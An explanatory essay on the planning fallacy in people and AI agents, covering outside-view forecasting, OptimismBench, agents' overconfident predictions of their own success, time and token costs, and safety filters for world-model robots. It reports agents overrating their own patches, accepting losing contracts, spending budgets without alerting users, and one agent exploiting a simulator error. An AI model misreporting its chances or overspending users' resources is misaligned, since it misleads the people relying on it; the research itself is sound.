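Buehler and his coauthors had students think aloud as they predicted when they would finish a project. The students mostly described how the coming work would go and said little about past projects. In another experiment, some students recalled earlier assignments before making a prediction, but their predictions were still too optimistic on average. Others also worked out when they would finish if the new assignment went like the old ones and described how that could happen, and this group's predictions were not too optimistic on average. When students explained why they had missed earlier deadlines, they tended to blame unusual events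 outside their control, which gave them a reason to ignore those delays the next time.

### The inside view and the outside view

A student who predicts when a thesis will be finished by going through the steps of the plan is taking what Kahneman and Lovallo called the *inside view*. To take the *outside view*, the student would base the prediction on how long other theses took.

The inside view can produce optimistic forecasts without any wishful thinking. Suppose a project has ten steps. Each usually takes one day, but has a one-in-five chance of taking four. Someone who imagines the most likely course of each step predicts ten days. The true average is:

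10 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) = 16 days

If each of ten independent steps in a plan has an 80% chance of going as imagined, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A forecast that assumes no delays is reasonable for each step but too short for the whole plan, because at least one delay is very likely. A machine that simulates only the most likely future would make the same mistake, so this part of the planning fallacy comes from the forecasting method rather than from human psychology.

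People's motives add to their optimism about plans. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes research in which rewards for finishing quickly made people's time predictions more optimistic by drawing their attention to their plans and away from past experience. *The social implications of planning* (Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone, 2006) found no optimistic bias when people made their predictions anonymously, which suggests that some optimism is meant to impress others.

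### Observers

In the 1994 experiments, observers who predicted when someone else would finish made the opposite error and overestimated how long the work would take. They also relied more on the person's past experience. An observer has no plan of their own to think through and less reason to excuse the earlier delays.

However, Chen and colleagues found that observers can be too optimistic as well. They studied Manifold, a website where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions. The price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability of "yes". In 6,150 markets, users had asked about their own futures, for example whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The average final price was 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the questions ended in "yes". In markets about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points.

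The gap appeared within a day of trading, even in markets where the person with the goal never traded. That day, observers lowered the prices of outside events toward the rate at which such events occur, but they did not do the same for personal goals. The gap was therefore not caused by people setting high opening prices for their own goals.

Perhaps the observers were hoping the person would succeed. Markets about outcomes the person would not want, such as a relapse, were not overpriced, which fits this explanation. The observers may also have lacked information. Strangers on Manifold can read the goal in the question but know little about the person's habits, so they have to forecast from the plan. If this were the reason, acquaintances should have done better than strangers, but observers who had interacted with the person before were no better at picking the winning side. It remains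 unclear from the study why the crowd was optimistic, but the results show that forecasters don't necessarily take the outside view when the plan is someone else's.

### Remedies

*Reference-class forecasting* is a procedure for taking the outside view. A planner collects similar past projects, measures how far their results differed from the original estimates, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. The theses took about 1.64 times as long as predicted (55.5 days compared with 33.9), so a student who now expects to need 30 days should plan for about 49.

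Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared this method with standard ways of forecasting the cost and duration of real projects, and it performed best on both. The method depends on finding similar enough projects, and it corrects the average but doesn't show which projects will run late. Chen and colleagues found this second limit when they used earlier Manifold markets to correct later ones. The correction improved the forecasts by only 1.5%, because the main problem was that the prices poorly separated the goals people would reach from those they wouldn't.

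Another remedy is the *premortem*, in which planners imagine that their plan has already failed and list the reasons. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than a critique or a list of pros and cons did. But lower confidence does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate, and other evidence is discouraging. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found that people who had written pessimistic scenarios for a task largely ignored them when predicting when they would finish. Even worst-case estimates can be too short, as the thesis students' were.

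A premortem may still prevent harm even if it doesn't improve forecasts. For example, a planner who thinks of a blocked fire exit can have it cleared without a better estimate of how likely a fire is.

### OptimismBench

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, included optimism bias and the planning fallacy among 30 human biases that they tested in 20 language models. They found evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked more closely at optimism. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, businesses and exercise habits. In one, a neighborhood clothing store is considering selling online. A model estimates the probability that the new channel becomes profitable and, in a separate prompt, the probability that it doesn't. The two estimates should add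 up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama score each pair like this:

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The researchers call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models they tested, 14 had a positive average. GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the highest, at +16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. Translating the scenarios into other languages changed the scores little.

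Another 15 questions stated the relevant odds or made them easy to calculate, for example by saying that a graduate program admits 25% of applicants. The skew on these was zero for every model, so the models were inconsistent only when they had to estimate the odds themselves.

### What the skew leaves out

To introduce the problem, Cho and Koshiyama describe a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. That sounds optimistic, but their formula gives:

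70 − (100 − 15) = −15

It counts the pair as pessimistic. The reason is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The skew is the sum of the two answers minus 100. Swapping the two answers does not change it, so a model that gave the startup a 15% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure would also score −15. A model that gave a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero, even if half of such startups failed.

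The average answers of six of the models, from a smaller set of runs, show how much this matters:

| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

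Gemini Pro 3.1 rated the bad outcomes as more likely than the good ones, and by a wider margin than Sonnet did. It still counts as optimistic because its high probabilities for the bad outcomes made its skew positive. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognize this problem, describing GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both probabilities and Sonnet as underestimating good outcomes. But nobody knows how often these invented scenarios would turn out well, so we can't tell whether Sonnet's 43.4% is too low. The skew shows that a model's two answers are inconsistent with each other, but it doesn't show that either one is wrong about the world.

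The same caution applies to the study's most interesting experiment, which compares models before and after *post-training*. A *base* model has learned only to continue text. Developers then post-train it with examples and rewards to produce a *chat* model that follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. Cho and Koshiyama tested 11 matched pairs:

| Model family | Pairs | Change in skew after post-training |
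|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

The two models in each pair have the same architecture and initial training, so post-training probably caused the change. The researchers suggest that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more, but they have not tested this. Some of the base models often failed to give a usable answer, including Mistral's base model, which failed about 89% of the time.

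A model's skew can become more positive without the model becoming more optimistic. The smallest Llama model went from −33.7 to +7.3, which means its paired answers added up to about 66 before post-training and 107 afterward. Its answers became more consistent because their sum moved closer to 100, but under the formula this counts as a large shift toward optimism.

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0. They compare this drop with the model's skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias. That comparison is loose, because the skew depends on two answers and a lower estimate is not always more consistent.

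### Forecasts of real events

Answers to questions about real events can eventually be checked against what happened, a check that OptimismBench lacks. Cho and Koshiyama cite two studies from 2024 as evidence that forecasting systems built on language models are approaching the accuracy of human crowds on prediction markets.

A strong bias toward good outcomes would probably have left these systems further behind the crowds in accuracy, but a weaker bias might not show up in accuracy scores, because they combine errors in both directions. Some developers build the outside view into their systems. For example, *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs its forecasting agents to start from the typical outcome of similar events so that a vivid story does not dominate the forecast.

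OptimismBench measures whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are right, so its results are compatible with near-human forecasting accuracy. That accuracy is also weak evidence that a model's plans are realistic. The crowd on Manifold was nearly accurate about outside events but too optimistic about personal goals, and an AI forecaster could show the same pattern. To test for the planning fallacy, researchers have to ask an agent about its own work.

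### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent tried to solve each task by writing a patch, a set of changes to the code. A second agent, built on the same language model, estimated the probability that the patch would work. It did so before the first agent started, and again while reviewing the finished patch. In a variant of the review, the second agent first had to search for bugs. It could read the code but not run it. The average estimates were:

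| Model | Actual success | Before the task | After review | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Such errors could lead an agent to do harm. Suppose it gains 1 unit if a change to a hospital's software works and causes 2 units of damage if it doesn't. With Gemini's figures after review, the agent expects:

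0.77 × 1 − 0.23 × 2 = +0.31

But the actual average is:

0.22 × 1 − 0.78 × 2 = −1.34

The reviewers' estimates also did a poor job of separating good patches from bad ones. In a random pair of one successful and one failed patch, the successful one had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the task did slightly better for all three models, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the estimate before the task was 45%, because the agent had noticed that the solution required a setting it could not look up. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

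When the second agent watched the work in progress, its confidence usually fell. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. But confidence fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting failure.

Looking for bugs, which resembles a premortem, reduced overconfidence in all three models. However, GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for working and failed patches, so the search did not make it better at finding failures. A statistical correction based on past results made GPT's probabilities much more accurate overall than the search did. With Gemini and Claude, the search lowered the estimates more for failed patches, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

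### Learning from failure

The students in 1994 needed to do more than recall earlier projects. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether language models learn from their record. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and solved the task, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. An agent that accepts a contract should therefore expect to earn:

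P(success) × 1 − P(failure) × 1 = 2 × P(success) − 1

At a true success rate of 50%, a model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, but if it estimates its chance of success at 75%, it predicts a profit of 50 cents per contract.

Each model could see the results of the contracts it had accepted, yet after eight contracts every model still predicted success more than half the time. Some still became more careful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little but learned to accept about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made about zero profit. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their bad decisions came mainly from poor forecasts rather than a taste for risk.

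These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do not all make the same mistake. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small research experiments and predicted the results. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high, while those from two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were too low. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents on average overestimated their own scores, and that giving them more information reduced the error.

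Task difficulty could explain some of this variation. An agent that always predicts a 75% chance of success will look overconfident on tasks it solves 25% of the time and underconfident on tasks it solves 90% of the time. Kaddour and colleagues used tasks that their agents usually failed, so their results do not show how the same agents would predict their success on easier tasks.

### Agents that predict their own time and costs

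The planning fallacy is mainly about time, and here most of the tested agents make the opposite error. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, including programming, web research and exam questions. They then timed the agents in separate runs without a deadline:

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high |
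|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% |

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found larger errors in older models on 68 shorter tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual duration and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Two small open models' median estimates were too short, but their estimates had no significant relationship to the actual times.

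Garikaparthi argues that language models have learned from text how long tasks take people but have no direct information about their own speed. On this account, GPT-5 took an outside view but chose the wrong reference class. It also relied on how hard a task sounded. Of 11 pairs in which the harder-sounding task was actually quicker, GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only two.

The agents' time estimates do seem to reflect that they are faster than people. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human would need about four times as long as the model itself would, but this adjustment may be too small.

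Costs are different again. Language models process text in small units called *tokens*, and companies usually charge by the token. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that all the models they tested underestimated how many tokens they would need for programming tasks. That looks like the planning fallacy, but the way agents use tokens suggests a simpler cause. At every step, the agent's program sends the model the whole conversation so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then 50 steps require:

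1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 input tokens

An agent that counted each new message only once would predict 50,000. Bai and colleagues found that input tokens were harder to predict than output tokens, but they did not test whether agents make this counting mistake.

Underestimating the resources a task needs matters most when the task is going badly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents in four environments and found that they were consistently too optimistic about their budgets. The agents kept using them on tasks they were unlikely to finish, when they should have alerted the user.

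### Whether people and machines share a cause

If agents had the human planning fallacy, they would underestimate how long their own work takes and be more realistic about the work of others. Most of the evidence contradicts this. The agents in AgentTime overestimated how long they would take. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review 25 patches from each other as well as their own. Both models were more confident in GPT's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. All four averages were too high, so a preference for its own work cannot explain a model's overconfidence.

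In *rTaste*, the agent that designed an experiment predicted its result no better than another copy of the same language model that saw only the starting research paper and five registered experiment plans. A student predicting how their own thesis will go has a plan, a reputation and excuses that an observer lacks. Two copies of a language model differ only in their prompts, so there is little reason to expect their predictions to differ as a student's and an observer's do.

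The comparison of base and chat models also makes a single human cause unlikely, although this evidence is limited because the skew does not measure optimism about real outcomes. If models simply absorbed optimism from human writing, base models should share it, but their skews ranged from −33.7 to +16.1. Post-training also pushed the skew in opposite directions in different model families, which should not happen if the bias came only from the limits of simulation. The split in *rTaste* between the Claude models and the others is better evidence because those forecasts had known results, but the models differed in ability as well as in training.

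More likely, machine optimism has several sources, one of which people share. A coding agent that judges a patch by how sensible it looks is taking the inside view, as is a stranger on Manifold who reads a person's goal without knowing their habits. Both can overestimate the chance of success without wanting it. Training could add something closer to a motive. If people prefer confident answers and developers reward a model for giving them, the model may learn to sound more certain than it should. Researchers could test this by post-training copies of one base model with different rewards and scoring each copy's forecasts of its own work.

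Unlike with people, developers can choose a model's training and give it an accurate record of its past performance. They can also leave the forecast to a statistical method. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes one that uses an agent's earlier runs to set an upper limit on how many steps a new task should take. People often stop an agent before it finishes, so the number of steps it would have needed is unknown. If the method counted only the finished runs, it would leave out many of the slowest ones and set the limit too low.

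## Agents that make their mistakes in a learned simulator

The coding agents that overrated their own patches could read the code but not run it. An agent with a world model can first try a plan in the model, where a crash damages nothing. In computer simulations, agents that practice this way collide much less often, and a related method has kept a real robot arm from spilling candy. But an agent that practices in a wrong model learns the wrong behavior, and a search for the best plan tends to pick plans whose predicted results are better than their real ones.

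### Practicing in rollouts

*Reinforcement learning* means learning by trial and error from rewards. Sutton's Dyna combined it with a learned model in a small maze. A newer program, which Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) describe in *SafeDreamer*, does the same with camera images, and it also keeps track of harm. It works in a loop:

1. The agent acts at random for a while and records what it observes, what it does, and the reward and cost that follow. A collision, for example, has a cost of 1.
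2. It trains a world model on the recordings. The model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called a *latent*, and predicts the next latent, the reward and the cost of each action.
3. Starting from recorded moments, the agent's *policy*, the network that chooses its actions, acts inside the model for 15 steps at a time.
4. The agent adjusts the policy toward actions that bring more predicted reward and less predicted cost. Two further networks, called critics, estimate the reward and cost that would come after the 15 steps.
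5. The agent uses the new policy in the real environment, adds the results to its recordings and returns to the second step.

The agent's goal is to earn as much reward as possible while its expected cost stays under a limit. To pursue both at once, it maximizes a single score:

score = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit)

The penalty weight λ rises when the cost is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, when it is under:

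λ ← max(0, λ + μ × (expected cost − limit))

Here μ sets how fast the weight changes. Suppose the limit is 2, μ is 0.1, and the agent can be reckless (reward 20, cost 10) or careful (reward 15, cost 1). With λ at zero, it is reckless. One update raises λ to 0.8. Recklessness then scores 20 − 0.8 × 8 = 13.6 and care scores 15 + 0.8 × 1 = 15.8, so the agent becomes careful. λ then falls by 0.1 at each update, and after three updates the agent is reckless again. To dampen such swings, one version of SafeDreamer also considers how the cost has been changing.

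A limit on expected cost still permits accidents. An agent that has 20 collisions in one run and none in the next nine averages 2 collisions per run, which satisfies a limit of 2.

SafeDreamer can also plan before each move, using a search like RoboJEPA's. In each of six rounds, it simulates 500 sequences of 15 actions, scales each sequence's predicted cost up to a full episode and discards those that exceed the limit. It bases the next round on the remaining sequences with the most predicted reward. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one predicted collision in 15 steps becomes a cost of about 67, so with a limit of 2 the planner avoids any sequence with a predicted collision if it can. When too few sequences stay within the limit, it ranks all of them by cost, so it still has a plan if every option involves some harm.

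### Reward and cost compared with other methods

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer mainly on simulated robots that have to reach goals without hitting obstacles. On five tasks with camera images, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent that also trains in a world model, and its safety-violation score was 94.3% lower. They also compared it with PPO, a standard method without a world model, in a driving simulator. SafeDreamer's car reached its destination in all ten tests, with an average violation score of 2.2. When traffic ahead was dense, it stopped and waited for the traffic to thin out. The PPO car, which had learned from a reward with penalties mixed in, arrived 72% of the time, with an average violation score of 14.1. Training and testing used the same road, so the results show little about driving elsewhere.

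Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, compared SafeDreamer with their own successor, SPOWL, and with several other methods. Their agents used position and distance readings instead of images. After 5 million steps of training, the average reward and cost per episode were:

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO with a cost limit of 2 | World model that ignores cost |
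|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Same, with more obstacles | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| Car-like robot, reach goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 33.4 / 103.3 |

The last column shows that a world model alone does not make an agent safe. The agent with the highest rewards also had the highest costs, because its training did not penalize collisions. SafeDreamer had lower costs than PPO on every task and higher rewards on three of the four. But it earned almost nothing on the button task, where a robot that stood still would have done about as well, since episodes begin clear of obstacles. With a looser cost limit of 25, PPO earned 18.4 on the car task, nearly three times SafeDreamer's reward, at a cost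 of 30.5. Which of the two did better therefore depends on how bad a collision is.

SPOWL plans only three steps ahead. It follows a plan only if the model predicts at least as much reward as for the policy's action, and no more cost. Otherwise it follows the policy. More than 60% of its actions came from plans.

The advantage over methods without a world model is hard to measure when the cost limits differ. *PIGDreamer* (2025), which gives the world model privileged information, reports a cost of 4.2 on the car task, compared with 23 to 28 for four methods without a world model. But those four had a limit of 25, while PIGDreamer had a limit of 2, so most of their cost was permitted. Other successors extend the idea to new settings. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies inside a model that predicts video, with a penalty weight that rises when the average cost exceeds a budget. *Constrained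 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) adds predicted costs to world models for teams of agents.

### Overriding an action before failure becomes inevitable

A policy with a low average safety penalty may still be about to do something dangerous. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns that a world model "does not replace a safety layer", though it can help an agent detect danger earlier. A safety layer can also be built on a world model. One example is a *latent safety filter*, which checks each action that a person or a policy proposes and overrides it if it would leave the robot unable to avoid failure.

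Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced the method in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their example is a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. Once the arm yanks up the closed end, the candy will spill whatever the arm does next, so a filter that waited for a visible spill would act too late.

The filter needs a classifier that gives each latent a safety margin, which is positive if the situation is acceptable and negative if the failure has happened. It then learns a safety value by practicing inside the world model:

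safety value = the smaller of (margin now, safety value after the best available action)

If the bag has a margin of +1 now but every available action leads to a spill with a margin of −1, the safety value is already −1. Because the formula keeps the worst margin instead of a sum, a good result later cannot make up for a spill. In a simulated task, a robot lifted a green block from between two red ones. The safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen over.

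During use, the filter predicts the situation one step after the proposed action. If the safety value there is too low, the robot instead takes the action with the highest safety value. To test this on a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor policy, using demonstrations in which the bag was lifted by its closed end with the opening sealed. When the bag was open, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not interfere with a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

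The filter still worked when the bag had a different color, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of M&M's bag. Those bags were stiffer, and the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

Other researchers have adapted the method. *AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator change what counts as a failure while the robot is running. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tests filters on a real humanoid robot walking around a bin. The filters use a camera, a laser scanner or both.

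A filter can also be too cautious. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trace part of the problem to the latent. Suppose it keeps the position of a rolling ball but drops its speed. A push toward a block might be safe for a slow ball and unsafe for a fast one, but the filter has to treat the two alike, so it can refuse the unsafe push only by refusing the safe one as well. To measure this, the researchers group similar latents and actions into cells and calculate:

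overlap = share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action

If the overlap is 30%, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30% of the safe actions in the data to catch every unsafe one. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only to recognize danger had less overlap than the world model's latent. With the same bound on missed dangers, the filter using this encoder refused fewer safe actions and the robot reached more goals.

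### Errors that build up over a rollout

Both the policies and the filters depend on predictions that feed into later predictions. If a model is right about each step 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the probability that a whole rollout is right is:

P(all n steps right) = 0.99ⁿ

The chance that a rollout contains no errors is 97% for 3 steps, 86% for 15 and 61% for 50. A model that seems almost perfect one step at a time therefore makes at least one error in about two of every five 50-step rollouts.

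Many errors don't affect the outcome. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the ones that do. They took a policy that wins the video game Pong by the full 21 points and ran it in a version where the screen blacked out at 15 random moments, which reduced its margin to 15 points. The ordinary game stood in for the world model, and the game with blackouts stood in for a real world that differs from it.

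To find out which blackouts mattered, the researchers replayed the game with some moments switched back to their ordinary version. They measured each moment's effect as the average change in the final score from switching it, over different combinations of other switched moments. The game lasted about 1,860 steps, too many to try every combination, so the program divided the game into halves, discarded any half that had no effect, and kept dividing the rest. After 11 rounds and 156 simulated games, it had found that two of the 15 blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the entire loss. The damage from the earlier one appeared only around step 600, when the policy lost a point.

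The 61% figure thus underestimates how often a plan works out as predicted. A model's average accuracy can still be too reassuring, though, because one wrong step in a thousand may decide the result.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in DIAMOND, a neural network trained to simulate Pong. Over 48 runs, it overpredicted the policy's score by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 points after 2,000. The second error is more than half the range of possible scores, which is -21 to 21. In one rollout, the model showed the ball slipping past the opponent, although the opponent returned it in the real game. Replacing a single earlier prediction with what really happened removed the false point. For the 14 rollouts whose scores were already wrong after 100 steps, the researchers needed an average of 2.7 such corrections when they chose steps by their effect on the score, and 6.0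 when they chose the steps where the predicted image was least accurate. A second learned model, of a robot arm moving a cube, predicted success in 21 of 23 episodes that had failed.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

The Pong model's errors mostly favored the player, and the study doesn't establish why. If errors were equally likely to help or hurt the player, they would partly cancel out over 2,000 steps. But even if a model's errors don't favor good outcomes, a planner using it can overestimate how well its plans will work.

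Suppose a planner compares ten equally good plans. The model's score for each one is its true value plus an independent error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, and since the true values are equal, that is the plan with the largest positive error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the winner looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. The gap grows with the number of plans:

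| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 500 | 3.04 |

A more thorough search therefore produces a more exaggerated forecast. The gap is smaller when the plans differ in true quality, because more of the winner's score then reflects how good it is. It is also smaller when the model makes the same error about every plan, since a shared error does not affect the ranking. SafeDreamer's 500 plans are neither equal nor independent, so 3.04 illustrates the effect but does not estimate its size in that program.

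Cost limits are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose ten plans each have a true cost of 3, the limit is 2, and the model's cost errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each plan has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. If one does, the planner treats it as safe and carries it out, although all ten break the limit.

Training a policy inside a model has a similar effect, because training keeps whatever behavior the model scores highly. The agent that learned to put out fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game had found one of the model's errors. The result resembles the planning fallacy, but it can occur without a wish to succeed or a memory that excuses earlier failures. The error comes from selecting behavior by the model's scores, so people who choose the most attractive of many imagined plans should make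 it too.

### Short rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

The simplest way to limit compounding errors is to keep rollouts short. SafeDreamer's rollouts last 15 steps, and SPOWL's plans last only 3. Replanning after every real step also helps, because each new rollout starts from a fresh observation instead of an old prediction.

The disadvantage is that the agent may detect a danger too late. Latyshev and colleagues tried judging plans only by the cost predicted over the next three steps. An agent that allows itself a cost of 1 in every three steps can have about 70 violations in an episode of 200, so they had to set the limit very low, and the agent then earned much less reward. The usual solution is to add a critic's estimate of everything that comes later:

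predicted cost = cost during the rollout + critic's estimate of the cost after it

This brings distant dangers back into the calculation, but the critic's estimates are also learned forecasts. Early in training, the critic predicted that nearly every plan was dangerous because the policy it was evaluating was still unsafe, so the agent hardly explored.

Another remedy is to penalize plans that the model knows little about. A common way to measure this is to train several predictors on the same data and see how much they disagree:

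adjusted value = predicted value − k × disagreement

The constant k determines how cautious the agent is. The predictions should agree where there is plenty of data, making the penalty small, but they usually differ where there is too little data to constrain them.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show what can happen without such a penalty. They trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a certain dangerous region. When asked what would happen if the car drove in, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained in this model would learn to treat the region as harmless. Their filter, UNISafe, counts strong disagreement among the predictors as a failure, so it avoids both the situations that the model predicts will go wrong and those that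 the model cannot predict.

They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack without dropping the top one, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and lack of knowledge (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

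The filter in the last row also avoided situations that remain unpredictable however much data the model has. It prevented slightly more failures than UNISafe, but it left many more tasks unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, UNISafe also prevented more collapses than the filter that considered only known failures.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Disagreement reveals an error only if the predictors make different errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictors had all learned the old speed, so their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle.

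Suppose every predictor expects the car to advance 1 meter per step, but it actually advances 1.5. The predictors don't disagree, so the penalty is zero for any k. Shortening the rollout doesn't solve the problem either. After three steps the forecast is 1.5 meters short, and if the obstacle is 4 meters away, the model shows the car stopping in time when it has crashed. Short rollouts limit how far errors accumulate, and uncertainty penalties discourage plans based on uncertain predictions, but neither corrects an error that every predictor makes from the first step.

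Another existing filter, ACoFi, adjusts its caution by checking whether its safety forecasts are consistent from one step to the next. It also let the car crash, because forecasts based on the same wrong model can be consistent.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot's sensors then report:

prediction error = distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the new observation

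The filter uses its recent prediction errors to set a radius around its next prediction, then evaluates the proposed action by the worst situation within that radius. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error jumped, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

They also tested it on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can, in 480 runs across four filters. When the camera images reached the world model late, their filter rescued the most throws that would otherwise have missed, twice as many as the next best filter. These runs replayed recorded movements, so they do not show how well the robot would have continued the task afterward. In a simulated task where the robot did have to continue, the filter left more episodes unfinished when the researchers disturbed the world model.

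This method can react only after the model has been wrong about something harmless. The car's speed differed noticeably from the model's prediction before the car reached the obstacle, which gave the filter time to react. If the model's first noticeable error is failing to predict the accident itself, as when a shelf gives way without warning, the method has no earlier error to learn from.

### Learning the cost of rare accidents

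An agent can practice avoiding an accident only if its model can generate one. SafeDreamer and SPOWL learn about collisions by having them. On the simple goal task, Latyshev and colleagues report an average training cost of 0.0160 per step for SafeDreamer and 0.0133 for SPOWL. Over 5 million steps, that adds up to:

SafeDreamer: 0.0160 × 5,000,000 = 80,000

SPOWL: 0.0133 × 5,000,000 = 66,500

PPO with a cost limit of 2 accumulated about 111,000, so the world models did prevent some harm during training. But the agents still made tens of thousands of mistakes outside their learned simulators, which was acceptable only because the "real" environment was also a computer simulation.

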